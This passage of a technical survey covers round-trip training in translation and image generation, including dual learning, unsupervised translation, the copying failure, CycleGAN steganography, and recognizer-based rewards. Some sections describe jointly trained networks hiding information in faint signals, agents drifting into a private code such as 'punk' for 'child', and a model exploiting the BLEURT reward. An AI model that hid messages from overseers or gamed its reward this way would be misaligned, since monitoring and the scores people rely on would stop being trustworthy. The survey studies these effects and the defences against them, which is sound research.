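$$r(x,y) = \alpha \log p_{\text{LM}}(y) + (1-\alpha)\log p(x \mid y), \qquad \alpha = 0.005.$$

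5. The English-to-French translator takes a policy-gradient step using this reward. The French-to-English translator takes an ordinary training step that makes $x$ more probable given $y$.

The system then repeats the procedure, starting with a French sentence and reversing the roles. Each translator thus serves as the inverse model for the other, and both keep learning.

Before starting the loop, Xia and colleagues trained both translators on paired sentences, using either 12 million pairs or a tenth of them. When dual learning began, half of each batch was still paired sentences, and they gradually reduced this share to zero. The table compares the result with ordinary training and with training on added back-translated data. The last column shows the BLEU score between English sentences and their reconstructions after translation into French and back.

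| Paired data | Method | English to French | French to English | Round trip from English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 million | Pairs only | 25.3 | 22.3 | 28.3 |
| 1.2 million | Back-translated data | 25.6 | 23.2 | 30.1 |
| 1.2 million | Dual learning | 28.7 | 27.5 | 48.9 |
| 12 million | Pairs only | 29.9 | 27.5 | 39.9 |
| 12 million | Back-translated data | 30.4 | 27.7 | 38.2 |
| 12 million | Dual learning | 32.1 | 29.8 | 51.8 |

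For French-to-English translation, dual learning with a tenth of the sentence pairs matched ordinary training with all of them. Within two years, the technique was part of a leading Chinese-to-English news translator. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (2018) describes that system, which combined dual learning on unpaired text with a second version that used paired text.

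### Translation with no paired sentences

In late 2017, *Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation* (Artetxe, Labaka and colleagues, 2017) and *Unsupervised Machine Translation Using Monolingual Corpora Only* (Lample, Conneau and colleagues, 2017) removed the paired sentences altogether. The following year, *Phrase-Based & Neural Unsupervised Machine Translation* (Lample, Ott and colleagues, 2018) reduced the approach to three components.

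The first is a rough starting point. Software can represent each word as a vector based on the words that appear near it. The vectors for two languages form similar shapes, so lining them up yields a crude dictionary without any translated text. For related languages, the 2018 system skipped the dictionary and used the word fragments that both languages share.

The second ingredient is knowledge of what sentences in each language look like. The neural systems learn this through *denoising*, which means restoring a sentence after a program has shuffled some of its words and, in some versions, dropped others.

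The third is back-translation, repeated as the model improves. The current model translates an English sentence into French, then trains to recover the English from that French. It does the same from French. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{back}} = \mathbb{E}_{y}\left[-\log p(y \mid u^*(y))\right] + \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[-\log p(x \mid v^*(x))\right],$$

where $v^*(x)$ is the model's current French translation of the English sentence $x$, and $u^*(y)$ is its current English translation of the French sentence $y$.

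This resembles dual learning, but the gradient stops at the intermediate translation, so only the second translator learns from the reconstruction error, as in Sennrich and colleagues' method. The 2018 group saw no improvement when they let the gradient continue into the first translator. Without that gradient, the first translator gets no direct reward for making the original sentence easy to recover from its output. It therefore has less incentive to develop a private code, although the two directions share weights, so training the second still affects the first.

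The first round begins with word-for-word translation. In one example from Lample and colleagues' 2017 paper, this turns a French caption about a busy street into "a photo a street crowded in city". After three rounds, the model translates the caption as "a picture of a crowded street in a city". On English-to-French captions, word-for-word translation scored 8.5 BLEU, while the model scored 27.5 after one round and 32.8 after three.

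On news text, which is harder, the best 2018 system reached 28.1 BLEU from English to French, about as good as the same kind of system trained on more than 100,000 paired sentences. Results were weaker for more distant languages, with 16.6 BLEU from Russian to English. A neural version scored 25.1 when it started with word vectors learned from both languages together, but only 10.5 when it started with random ones. The 2018 paper calls learning to translate from unpaired text "ill-posed" because there are many ways to match the sentences of two languages, and it treats the initialization as a way of choosing among them.

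### Round-trip reinforcement learning for low-resource languages

Recent systems start from a pretrained model that can already translate in both directions. *Zero-Shot Dual Machine Translation* (2018) describes an early version of this design, in which one multilingual model translated sentences into another language and back, and learned from rewards for fluency and for reconstructing the originals.

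In January 2026, Attia and Fikri applied the idea to languages with little translated text in *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning*. They took the 600-million-parameter and 1.3-billion-parameter versions of NLLB, a family of models that translates among about 200 languages, and trained them further on 6,000 English sentences. NLLB had already learned the other languages in its original training, so the method only avoids the need for new pairs, which is a weaker claim than the one made for the 2017 systems.

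During training, the model first samples four translations of an English sentence into the other language, then four back-translations of each into English. The reward is the chrF++ score between the back-translation and the original sentence. chrF++ measures overlap in short runs of characters as well as words, so a word with the right stem and the wrong ending gets partial credit. GRPO with a KL penalty then updates the model.

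The gradient applies only to the second phase, so the model is directly trained only to translate back, for example from Wolof into English, with its own imperfect Wolof as the input and real English as the target. This is close to classic back-translation, with a reward in place of the usual loss. Translation from English into Wolof can improve only through the weights that the two directions share.

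Translation still improved. The table gives the smaller model's chrF++ scores (0 to 100) for translating from English into each language, measured against human translations. The third column shows a baseline that used the same round trip but trained the model to predict the original sentence word by word.

| Language | Before | Round trip, ordinary training | Round trip, reinforcement learning | Back-translated data |
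|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central Aymara | 24.4 | 26.7 | 28.1 | 27.3 |
| Wolof | 20.7 | 22.8 | 24.0 | 23.6 |
| Dyula | 18.0 | 21.9 | 22.5 | 20.1 |
| Friulian | 45.8 | 46.3 | 47.6 | 47.4 |
| Bhojpuri | 43.1 | 41.6 | 44.0 | 45.4 |
| Russian | 48.8 | 51.6 | 52.8 | 53.3 |
| Average | 33.5 | 35.2 | 36.5 | 36.2 |

(The paper reports an average of 34.9 before training, which doesn't match its own rows.) So the round trip with ordinary training added about 1.7 points, and reinforcement learning added another 1.3. For the larger model, the average rose from 35.5 to 38.2, slightly below the 38.4 from back-translated data. But the round trip requires only English text, while back-translated data requires text in the target language, so the round trip is most attractive for languages with little written text online.

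Attia and Fikri also compared rewards. Averaged over six combinations of language and model size, chrF++ alone raised the one-way score by 2.47 points, an equal mix of chrF++ and BLEU by 2.41, and BLEU alone by 1.60. BLEU is probably too sparse a signal for weak translators because it gives no credit for a nearly correct word.

The reward does not score the intermediate text, so the translations could have become gibberish that only the model could decode. To test for this, the researchers scored the translations before and after training, using a separate language model for each language. The translations became more probable in five of the six languages and slightly less probable in Bhojpuri. Many were still wrong. In one Friulian example, a sentence about a baker who keeps dog treats on hand was translated as one about a baker holding dogs' bells.

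### Other recent systems

*DuPO* (She, Bao and colleagues, 2026) rewards the forward translation itself, which is closer to dual learning. The model, Seed-X-7B, translates a sentence and then translates it back, and GRPO raises the probability of the translations whose back-translations best match the original. Across 756 language directions, the score on COMET, a neural network that predicts human ratings, rose from 87.0 to 89.1, and BLEU rose from 28.8 to 30.3. Human experts gave the trained model 3.67 out of 4, about the same as GPT-4o and better than Google Translate's 3.44. They did not rate Seed-X-7B before the training, so the human scores don't show how much the reward contributed. The researchers also collected 7,000 paired sentences from the development portion of the benchmark used for the automatic test, so the gains are slightly weaker evidence that models can learn without pairs.

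In *Improving Long-Context Translation via Self-Supervised Dual Learning*, Cheng, She and colleagues (2026) use a similar reward for whole documents, where models tend to lose or distort information. They report gains on documents longer than those in training and on target languages absent from training. In *Learning to Translate by Translating*, Liu, Yin and colleagues report an 80% improvement over their base model from a loop that compares meaning instead of wording. A relative gain that large may partly reflect a weak starting score.

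### The copying failure

Suppose a model has to translate an English sentence into Wolof but outputs the English sentence unchanged. The return translator, which has to produce English, also leaves the sentence unchanged, so the reconstruction is perfect. A real translation almost never scores as well, because a few words come back as synonyms. Copying is therefore the best strategy under a pure round-trip reward. The same holds for images, where two generators that change nothing have a round-trip loss of zero. CycleGAN's nearly unaltered dogs come close to this solution. CycleGAN discourages copying by using a discriminator that can tell a dog from a cat.

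Dual learning's fluency reward penalises copying, since an English sentence is very improbable French, but the weight on that reward is tiny. Suppose copying lowers the French log-probability by 200 and raises the log-probability of recovering the source by 20. The fluency term then falls by $0.005 \times 200 = 1$, while the recovery term rises by $0.995 \times 20 = 19.9$. The vocabulary probably gave more protection. Xia and colleagues' translator could output only the 30,000 most common words in its French training text, so it could not write most English sentences. Training on real pairs beforehand also meant that it began far from copying.

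Unsupervised systems can also learn to copy during the denoising step. Artetxe and colleagues note that reproducing an uncorrupted sentence in the same language is "essentially a trivial copying task" that requires no knowledge of either language. They therefore swap neighbouring words at random, making half as many swaps as there are words, so that the model has to learn word order to undo them. Lample and colleagues' 2017 system drops each word with a probability of 10% and moves the others by up to three places. Without this noise, its English-to-French score fell from 27.5 to 16.8.

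Noise doesn't ensure that the output is in the right language, so the systems handle that separately. Artetxe and colleagues use a different decoder for each language. The 2018 system uses one decoder and one vocabulary for both, and the first token specifies which language to write. The decoder learns what that token means by denoising sentences in each language.

Attia and Fikri's reward has no penalty for copying, so an English sentence copied through both phases would score 100. They instead monitored the outputs for copying and repetition. The KL penalty probably helped, as did updating only the second phase, which removes the direct reward for copying in the first. Their rising scores against human translations are good evidence that copying did not dominate, because English text has little overlap with Aymara or Wolof. Cheng and colleagues reward the forward translation, so they need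 a stricter check. Their reward filters out copies and passages that drift into the wrong language before scoring reconstruction and fluency.

### How well round-trip scores track translation quality

The best evidence that round-trip scores track translation quality comes from using them to choose between models. In 2017, Lample and colleagues had no paired sentences to measure quality during training, so they used round-trip BLEU as a substitute. They later checked it against one-way BLEU, which compares a model's output with real translations. The rank correlation was 0.95 on average for deciding when to stop a training run and 0.75 for choosing between training settings. In the second case, the chosen model was sometimes 1 or 2 BLEU points worse than the one they would have picked using 500 paired sentences. The 2018 group found the round-trip score reliable for Transformers, the architecture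 behind today's language models, but not always for the older LSTM networks, so they used 100 paired sentences for those instead.

Round-trip scores track one-way translation quality much less closely once a system trains on them. In the experiments by Xia and colleagues with 1.2 million pairs, dual learning raised one-way scores by 3.4 and 5.2 points and the round-trip score by 20.7. That system also beat an ordinary system trained on 12 million pairs by 9 points on the round trip from English, yet it was 1.2 points worse from English to French and no better from French to English. Part of the extra round-trip gain probably came from the return translator adapting to patterns in the other translator's output. The two kinds of score can also move in opposite directions. With 12 million pairs, adding back-translated data slightly improved translation both ways but lowered the round-trip score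 from 39.9 to 38.2.

The return translator can also make a good translation look bad. In an example from She and colleagues, "the quick brown fox" is correctly translated into German with "schnelle" for "quick". If the return translator then produces "the fast brown fox", a measure of word overlap penalizes the German translation for the return translator's word choice.

A comparison based on meaning would not penalize "fast", but the model can exploit the new measure. Attia and Fikri tried using BLEURT, a neural network trained to predict human ratings, to measure the similarity between the original and the returned English. The model quickly found outputs that BLEURT scored highly, while its translations into Central Aymara got worse until their chrF++ score, which measures overlap with human translations, collapsed. The training reward was still high, so only the chrF++ score revealed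 the problem.

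## Why do jointly trained models hide information in their outputs?

Jointly trained models hide information in their outputs because a round-trip loss rewards them for recovering the whole input, and a correct output often contains too little information to rebuild it. When both networks can be adjusted during training, they tend to learn a faint signal that one adds to the output and the other decodes to recover what is missing. The football summaries with two extra bits in their wording were an invented example. The best-documented real case is a CycleGAN that turned aerial photographs into maps.

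### Roof details in a plain grey area

Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained a CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. (Steganography means hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary.) One generator, $G$, turned photographs into maps, and the other, $F$, turned maps back into photographs. When they tested it on new photographs, the maps looked right, but the photographs that $F$ rebuilt from them were nearly identical to the originals, including details that maps don't show. For example, one white roof had a pattern of black dots. The map showed that area as solid grey, yet $F$ restored the dots exactly. This happened with nearly every photograph, and with other datasets.

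To find the missing details, Chu and colleagues processed the maps with a technique that exaggerates contrast within small neighbourhoods. Fine texture appeared in areas that look empty to the eye. They then added random noise $z$ to each map and measured how much the rebuilt photograph changed:

$$V = \mathbb{E}\,\|F(G(x)+z) - F(G(x))\|_1.$$

With independent noise at each pixel, $V$ came close to its maximum once the noise reached about 3 of 256 brightness levels, which is too faint to see. Saving the map as a JPEG, which discards fine detail, also destroyed the reconstruction. Smoother noise, which shifts neighbouring pixels together, had little effect. So $F$ relied mostly on tiny differences between neighbouring pixels, and much less on the broad shapes and colours a person would see in the map.

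Another experiment tested how the hidden signals combine. The researchers pasted a tree onto a grass field in two copies of a photograph, in a different spot in each. They ran both copies through $G$ and subtracted the map of the unedited photograph from each result, which left two faint patterns, one per tree. When they added both patterns to the original map, $F$ drew both trees and no stray artifacts. The effects added almost linearly, as expected for such small changes. However, each pattern spread far beyond the tree's position, and adding one to a different map sometimes produced artifacts instead of a tree.

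### How training produces the signal

Many photographs match the same map, because a map leaves out details such as roof colours and the positions of trees. $F$ cannot reliably recover these details from a plain, correct map, so the round-trip loss stays well above zero. However, the map's pixels have plenty of room to store them. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 colour values, and each can store one bit by being either raised one brightness level or left alone. That gives 24 kilobytes, roughly the size of a JPEG photograph of the same dimensions.

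Gradient descent finds this room without any search. To update $G$, training traces the reconstruction error back through $F$, which shows how to change each pixel of the map to reduce that error. Researchers use the same calculation to make *adversarial examples*, inputs with tiny changes that make a network produce a chosen output. Chu and colleagues started from an arbitrary map and adjusted its pixels until $F$ produced an unrelated photograph of their choosing, yet the map still looked the same. Ordinary training teaches $G$ to make such adjustments in a single pass.

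Training also changes $F$. As it went on, smaller and smaller adjustments were enough to make $F$ produce a chosen photograph, so $F$ was becoming more sensitive to faint patterns. Chu and colleagues describe this as $F$ "cooperating" in an attack on itself. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of unexpected machine-learning results, classes the case as collusion. The word fits the outcome, but each network is only being updated to reduce a shared loss. A frozen $F$ could not adapt like this, although a generator can still find artifacts that exploit it.

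Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko (2019) suggest in *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs* that the discriminator misses the signal, even though real maps don't contain it, because it never sees a real and a generated map of the same place. They trained CycleGAN to turn frames from a driving game into label maps, in which each colour stands for a class of object. The system labelled one car as part building and part tree, then rebuilt the car perfectly. The round trip doesn't penalize a wrong translation like this when a hidden signal carries the details needed to rebuild the original.

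Unequal information isn't the whole explanation, because Bashkirova and colleagues also found the hidden signal when each frame had one exact counterpart. In that experiment, the models translated between two computer-rendered actors performing the same actions against the same backgrounds. Perhaps a faint copy of the input is easier to learn than the correct pose of the other actor.

### Noise and the guess loss

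The simplest defence is to corrupt the output before the return trip. Bashkirova and colleagues changed the loss to

$$\mathcal{L} = \|F(G(x)+\Delta) - x\|_1,$$

where $\Delta$ is fresh random noise of about eight brightness levels in two of their three experiments. Any signal that the noise drowns out no longer helps reconstruction, so training has less reason to produce it.

Their second defence, the *guess loss*, adds another discriminator that receives an original image and its reconstruction in random order and guesses which is which. The generators train to fool it. Traces of a hidden signal should be easier to detect when both images show the same scene.

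To measure the hidden signal, they replaced each pixel of a generated label map with the nearest colour that real label maps use. This keeps the visible labels but erases small offsets. Their "reconstruction honesty" score is the resulting increase in error:

$$RH = \mathbb{E}\left[\|F(\lfloor G(x)\rfloor) - x\| - \|F(G(x)) - x\|\right],$$

where $\lfloor\cdot\rfloor$ stands for the colour replacement. Despite the name, lower is better, and zero means that the small offsets made no difference. They also measured how quickly reconstructions changed as they added noise. The last column of the table gives the overlap between generated and true labels, from 0 to 1.

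| Data | Method | Honesty score (lower is better) | Noise sensitivity | Label overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving game | CycleGAN | 27.4 | 446.9 | 0.157 |
| Driving game | With noise | 9.2 | 94.2 | 0.167 |
| Driving game | With guess loss | 11.4 | 212.6 | 0.169 |
| Aerial maps | CycleGAN | 21.8 | 251.2 | 0.175 |
| Aerial maps | With noise | 12.3 | 222.2 | 0.187 |
| Aerial maps | With guess loss | 7.5 | 235.4 | 0.184 |

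Both defences reduced the hidden signal a lot and improved the translations a little. A system trained on pairs reached overlaps of 0.337 and 0.234, so hidden information was only one of CycleGAN's problems. The comparison is also imperfect, because most of the defended runs gave the round trips less weight. Plain CycleGAN used a weight of 10 in each direction, while the guess-loss runs used between 1 and 2. The fairest test is noise on the aerial maps, which kept the weights at 10 and still lowered the honesty score from 21.8 to 12.3.

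A good honesty score doesn't guarantee a good translation. UNIT, another image translator trained with round trips, had an honesty score of 6.4 on the driving game but a label overlap of only 0.044.

Noise reduces the amount of information an image can hide but does not eliminate it. If the hidden signal has strength $s$ and the noise has strength $\sigma$, each colour value can carry at most $\tfrac12\log_2(1+s^2/\sigma^2)$ bits. A signal one fifth as strong as the noise could still carry about 5,600 bits in a 256-by-256 colour image, enough for a crude sketch of the lost details but not for every roof tile.

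The guess loss doesn't limit capacity, because a perfect hidden code would give a perfect reconstruction, which no discriminator could tell from the original. At most, the guess loss makes an imperfect code harder to use, and the system trained with it still hid road markings. The system also mislabelled a white and green truck of a kind missing from the training data. It marked the green part as vegetation and the white part as building, and the reconstruction still roughly resembled a truck. The information had moved into visible but incorrect labels, so a generator can still encode information in its visible output when a hidden code is blocked.

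### Filtering out fine detail

Since the hidden signal sits in fine detail, a filter can remove it more selectively than added noise can. In *Focus on Content not Noise*, Utz, Weise and colleagues (2023) used CycleGAN to create synthetic training data for software that finds cell nuclei in microscope images. CycleGAN turned masks made of random ellipses into realistic images. In a severe case, the image showed only one nucleus, yet the return generator rebuilt the whole mask almost perfectly. The discriminator was unlikely to penalize the missing nuclei, because an image with fewer nuclei looks just as real.

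Their remedy uses the discrete cosine transform, also used in JPEG compression, which rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns from coarse to fine. They set the finer half of these patterns to zero before passing the image to the return generator, but gave the discriminator the unfiltered image. This removes all room for hidden information in the finer patterns but leaves the coarser ones unaffected. It can also remove real texture, which matters little if the return generator only has to draw an outline.

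They then trained StarDist, a network that outlines nuclei, on the generated images and the rebuilt masks, and tested it on real microscope images. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of detections that are correct with the share of real nuclei found. A detection counted as correct only if it overlapped a real nucleus by at least 75%.

| CycleGAN version | Varied nuclei (DSB) | Uniform nuclei (BBBC039) |
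|---|---|---|
| Plain | 43.3 | 77.3 |
| Frequency filter | 67.4 | 85.7 |
| Added noise | 44.5 | 61.1 |
| Denoising network | 62.4 | 82.6 |

At a looser threshold of 50%, the filter raised the score on the varied nuclei from 68.6 to 74.0. All the gain came from fewer false detections, and the share of real nuclei found fell slightly. This makes sense if the plain system's masks included nuclei that its images didn't show, since StarDist would then learn to report cells that aren't there. Adding noise removed the hidden signal but made training unstable, and scores on both datasets varied by dozens of points across three runs.

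*Reducing Steganography in Cycle-Consistency GANs* (Porav, Musat and Newman, 2019) introduced the denoising network, placing it between the two generators to remove faint, fine patterns. Utz and colleagues found that some of the hidden signal survived, since the rebuilt masks still contained nuclei missing from the images. Training can trace the error back through the denoiser, so it can favour patterns that the denoiser doesn't remove.

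### Removing the incentive

Chu and colleagues proposed providing a separate place for the extra information. If the map had a fourth channel besides red, green and blue, $G$ could store the photograph's details there without altering the visible image. $G$ could still hide them in the colors, but doing so would have little benefit.

*StegoGAN* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) adapts this idea to collections that differ in content. One test translated brain scans from one type of MRI to another. The source scans were all healthy, but 60% of the target scans showed tumours. An ordinary GAN learns to match the target collection, so it adds tumours to scans of healthy brains.

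StegoGAN deals with this during training. When it translates a tumour scan into the healthy collection's style, a small network separates the features that have no counterpart there. These features go directly to the return generator instead of through the intermediate image, and added noise disrupts any faint copy of them in that image. The return generator also receives tumour features when it translates healthy scans in training, so it doesn't have to invent tumours to satisfy the discriminator. After training, the system runs without this direct route. On 335 healthy test scans, a detector wrongly marked 1.1 of every 10,000 pixels as tumour with StegoGAN, compared with 21.9 with CycleGAN.

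The side channel needs a penalty to keep it small, or the network sends all the information through it instead of through the image. In a test on maps, a measure of how far generated images differ from real ones rose from 77 to 271 without the penalty. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the penalty's weight is a subjective decision about which information counts as having no counterpart.

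Simpler changes can reduce the incentive to hide information. Bashkirova and colleagues gave a lower weight to the round trip that starts from the richer collection, and other researchers drop one direction entirely. Unsupervised translation systems stop the gradient at the intermediate sentence. All of these changes also make the round trip a weaker check on what the output preserves.

### Newer image models

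Recent image systems still train on round trips, now with diffusion and flow matching instead of GANs. *CycleDiff* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) jointly trains networks that translate between photographs and label maps or edge drawings. These pairs are as unequal in detail as photographs and street maps. *Bootstrap Your Generator* (2026) and *HorizonWeaver* (2026), an editor for driving scenes, each train one model to make an edit and then reverse it. Both penalize any difference between the result and the original, to keep edits from damaging the rest of the picture.

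Faint traces of the original would satisfy these losses as well as visible details would. For instance, if an edit removes a red car, the reverse edit has to restore that particular car. The measurements above all come from GANs, so they don't show whether newer models also hide information. An easy test is to save the edited image as a JPEG before reversing the edit, then check whether the details the edit removed still come back.

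### Language drift

Language models that train together can develop private codes as well. Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, measured this with a game in which Agent A translated a French image caption into English and Agent B translated the English into German. The researchers had first trained both agents on ordinary translated text. During the game, Agent A's reward was the log-probability that Agent B gave to the correct German caption, while Agent B learned to predict that caption from Agent A's message. The French and German captions have the same meaning, so the game is close to a round trip. The reward did not depend on whether the message was good English.

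Lee and colleagues had real English captions, so they could score the message as well as the final German. The table gives BLEU scores against the real captions.

| Training in the game | English message | Final German |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| Agent B only | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| Both agents | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| Both, with image reward | 14.2 | 26.2 |
| Both, with language-model reward | 23.6 | 27.7 |
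| Both, with both rewards | 24.8 | 28.1 |

Training both agents raised the German score by 8.2 points and cut the English score by 14.8. Training Agent B alone raised the German score by 6.1 points without any drift, so training Agent A too added only 2.1.

The messages kept many nouns but lost much of their grammar, and some words changed meaning. In one run, Agent A wrote "punk" for "child" in 15 of the 35 captions that mentioned a child. Agent B could still translate "a punk sitting" into the correct German for a sitting child. The training text never linked the two words, so the new meaning must have developed during the game.

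Lee and colleagues tried two anchors. The first added a reward for messages to which a frozen English language model assigned high probability. This restored most of the English score, but fluent English can still have the wrong meaning. In their example, "democracy is a political system" could be the code for two elephants and a lion. The second anchor rewarded messages from which a frozen image-retrieval model could pick out the captioned picture, which ties the words to something outside the game. With both anchors, the researchers saw no swaps like "punk" for "child". When they trained the language model only on image captions, the English score reached 26.2, almost its starting level. The anchors reduce the reward for using a code, but Agent A can still write one and still gains if Agent B decodes it.

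Continuing to train on the original text can also limit drift, but it can lower the task score. In *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) replayed the original translations while the agents played the same game. A low weight on the replay gave a high German score but let the English drift, while a high weight preserved the English but left the German score up to 3.6 points below that of their own method.

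That method trains the agents in repeated rounds:

1. Copy the current pair of agents, and train the copies on the game for a limited number of steps.
2. Have the copied Agent A write English messages for many French captions.
3. Train the original Agent A to imitate those messages, but only briefly.
4. Train the original Agent B to understand the updated Agent A, then start the next round.

A model that imitates another only briefly should pick up its regular habits more easily than its odd ones, so much of the new code is lost between rounds. In most rounds, the imitator wrote more probable English than the copy it learned from. Ordinary joint training raised the German score by 11.3 points but lowered the English score by 10.2, while the new method raised German by 12.6 and kept English steady. Yet when Lu and colleagues stopped the rounds and returned to ordinary joint training, the English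 score dropped sharply while the German score kept rising. The method had been removing the code as it formed, but the incentive to create one remained.

In both studies, the highest German scores came from agents whose training limited drift, although heavy replay of the original text did worse than ordinary joint training. Limiting drift may be a greater disadvantage in other settings. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) proves that, for a single language model trained on problems with checkable answers, limiting drift also limits the highest reward the model can reach. This limit applies to the best possible score, and the translation agents were probably far below theirs. The paper also found that runs with the same starting model and data drifted differently, so a model from one run may be unable to read text from another. This is another reason to use a held-out inverse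 model. If the training partner recovers the input and the held-out model does not, the two trained models probably share a private code.

Another approach is to check the vocabulary directly. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) tests agents on shared events, certifies the terms on which they rarely disagree, and restricts their reasoning to those terms. This reduced disagreement between fine-tuned language models by 51%. But agents can agree on a word without using it in its ordinary sense. If two agents both use "punk" to mean "child", the test will catch this only if at least one other participant uses words as people do.

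## How do captioners and other recognizers train image, video and speech generators?

Captioners and other recognizers train a generator by scoring how well they can recover its input (a prompt, action or words) from its output. Most recent systems freeze the recognizer so that it can't develop a private code with the generator. For images, the recognizer can either rebuild the input, which is then compared with the original, or calculate the probability of the original prompt given the image.

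### Rebuilding the input

Bahng and colleagues rebuild the input, and do so in both directions. To score a caption, Stable Diffusion 3 draws a picture from it. DreamSim, a network designed to reflect human judgements of visual similarity, then compares that picture with the original. To score an image, the captioner LLaVA-1.5-13B describes it, and SBERT, which represents sentences as vectors, compares the description with the prompt:

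$$s_{\text{caption}} = \text{DreamSim}\big(\text{image},\ \text{SD3}(\text{caption})\big), \qquad s_{\text{image}} = \text{SBERT}\big(\text{prompt},\ \text{LLaVA}(\text{image})\big).$$

Drawing a picture for every caption is slow, so they calculated the scores once, for outputs based on about 7,600 photographs and their descriptions. This gave 398,000 comparisons between captions and 468,000 between images. A small network called CycleReward then learned to predict the winner of each comparison. If $y^+$ scored higher than $y^-$ for the input $x$, the network's loss is

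$$-\log \sigma\big(R(x,y^+) - R(x,y^-)\big),$$

where $R$ is its own score and $\sigma$ converts the difference into a probability.

CycleReward was more accurate than the scores it learned from. On a test of detailed captions, with ratings from three large models as the reference, it ordered 60.5% of pairs correctly, compared with 56.5% for the raw scores. On images rated by people, it reached 55.5%, compared with 52.5%. A single reconstruction is noisy, and learning from many comparisons probably averages out some of the noise. The order of the scores was more useful for training than their size. When a version trained only on captions learned to predict the scores themselves instead of their order, its accuracy on the caption test fell from 58.0% to 41.9%.

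Agreement with human preferences is modest. On samples from five human-labelled datasets, the raw scores matched the human choice in 54.5% to 61.2% of pairs and CycleReward in 61.3% to 67.7%, compared with 50% expected by chance. Some of the disagreement is reasonable because people also care about style and beauty, but some comes from errors in the reconstruction. In one case, a faithful image lost because LLaVA's description included invented details. In another, a short caption beat a detailed one because Stable Diffusion 3 generated a poor image from the detailed one.

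The comparisons can also train a generator without a separate reward model. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) raises the probability of the preferred output in each pair and lowers that of the rejected one, relative to a frozen copy of the generator. When Bahng and colleagues used DPO on Stable Diffusion 1.5, its score for getting colours right rose from 37.0 to 42.4 out of 100, compared with 39.1 after training on the human choices in Pick-a-Pic v2. The human choices worked slightly better for counting and for short prompts. A captioner trained with DPO improved from 26.5 to 30.6 on a detailed captioning test, compared with 28.0 when it learned from GPT-4V's preferences.

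### Scoring the prompt's likelihood

When the input is text, a vision-language model can score the original prompt directly, which avoids errors in a sampled reconstruction. PromptEcho (Liu and colleagues) and SpectraReward (Huang and colleagues) both use the likelihood reward defined earlier, the average log-probability of the prompt's tokens given the image, with small differences. PromptEcho first gives the recognizer the instruction "Describe this image in detail", the same instruction it was given to write the training captions. SpectraReward omits the instruction for most recognizers. It also excludes the end-of-text token, whose probability is often very low for reasons unrelated to the image. Excluding this token raised the score on GenEval, a test of objects, counts, colours and positions, from 88.5 to 89.5.

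The next table shows the results on GenEval and on TIIF-Bench, which tests more complex instructions in short and long versions. Each cell gives the score before and after training.

| Reward | Generator | GenEval | TIIF, short prompts | TIIF, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptEcho | Z-Image | 75 → 82 | 84.9 → 88.5 | 83.2 → 88.9 |
| PromptEcho | QwenImage-2512 | 74 → 79 | 84.9 → 85.5 | 83.3 → 86.5 |
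| SpectraReward | Z-Image | 81.9 → 91.0 | 86.6 → 92.3 | 86.0 → 93.1 |
| SpectraReward | Qwen-Image | 87.9 → 90.5 | 82.4 → 92.5 | 78.8 → 90.0 |
| SpectraReward | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 79.8 → 85.7 | 74.0 → 84.4 | 73.2 → 84.6 |
| SpectraReward | BAGEL | 84.0 → 88.3 | 75.2 → 85.2 | 78.6 → 84.8 |

Every generator improved on every test. Even the untrained Z-Image scores differently in the two papers, so the test conditions must have differed, which makes the two rewards hard to rank. Neither paper compares its reward with CycleReward on the same generator.

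Liu and colleagues also tested their models on 2,000 long captions from the same source as the training captions. Gemini 3 Flash, which comes from a different developer than the recognizer, compared images generated before and after training. It picked the trained Z-Image's image in 61.5% of cases and the original model's in 34.7%. For QwenImage-2512, the figures were 53.3% and 37.0%.

The same recognizer is much less useful if it has to state a score. When Liu and colleagues asked theirs to rate each image, training on the ratings left Z-Image slightly worse than before on the long captions. Huang and colleagues compared three ways of questioning the same model:

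| Reward used to train BAGEL | GenEval | TIIF, short | TIIF, long |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 84.0 | 75.2 | 78.6 |
| Rating from 1 to 5 | 77.7 | 67.5 | 76.0 |
| Probability of "yes" to "Does this figure show …?" | 83.1 | 77.4 | 78.9 |
| Likelihood of the prompt | 89.5 | 85.1 | 84.3 |

Liu and colleagues argue that these models were pretrained to predict text from images, whereas judging an image takes reasoning that is prone to hallucination. Ties may be another reason, because many images for one prompt receive the same rating on a five-point scale, which leaves little signal for group-relative training. A comparison by Huang and colleagues supports Liu and colleagues' explanation. An only pretrained version of Gemma 3 12B was a better recognizer than the instruction-tuned version, with GenEval scores of 88.7 and 87.5.

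Averaging over all the tokens could hide a small mistake when the prompt is long. Huang and colleagues tried rescaling each token's score before averaging, but the results were mixed. One version raised the long-prompt TIIF score from 84.3 to 85.1 but lowered GenEval from 89.5 to 88.4. The likelihood also covers only what the prompt mentions, so an image of hot coffee without steam may lose little reward, even though the prompt implies steam.

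A general reward can carry over to new tests better than a narrow one. When Huang and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 on the GenEval score itself, the model scored 92.8 on GenEval and 75.3 on TIIF's long prompts. Training with SpectraReward, the more general reward, gave 85.7 on GenEval but 84.6 on TIIF's long prompts.

Liu and colleagues adapted the likelihood reward to advertising posters by having the recognizer predict the text that should appear on the poster, sorted into titles, selling points and so on. On 5,000 test cases, the share of posters that another model judged to have every character correct rose from 68% to 75%.

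These rewards need no human ratings, but training with them still takes a lot of computation. Liu and colleagues trained Z-Image for 100 hours on 32 processors, and QwenImage-2512 took about twice as long on the same processors, or roughly 6,400 processor-hours. Huang and colleagues trained BAGEL on 32 A100 processors for 380 steps, with 16 images for each of 32 prompts per step, or about 195,000 images in total.

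### Does the recognizer have to match the generator?

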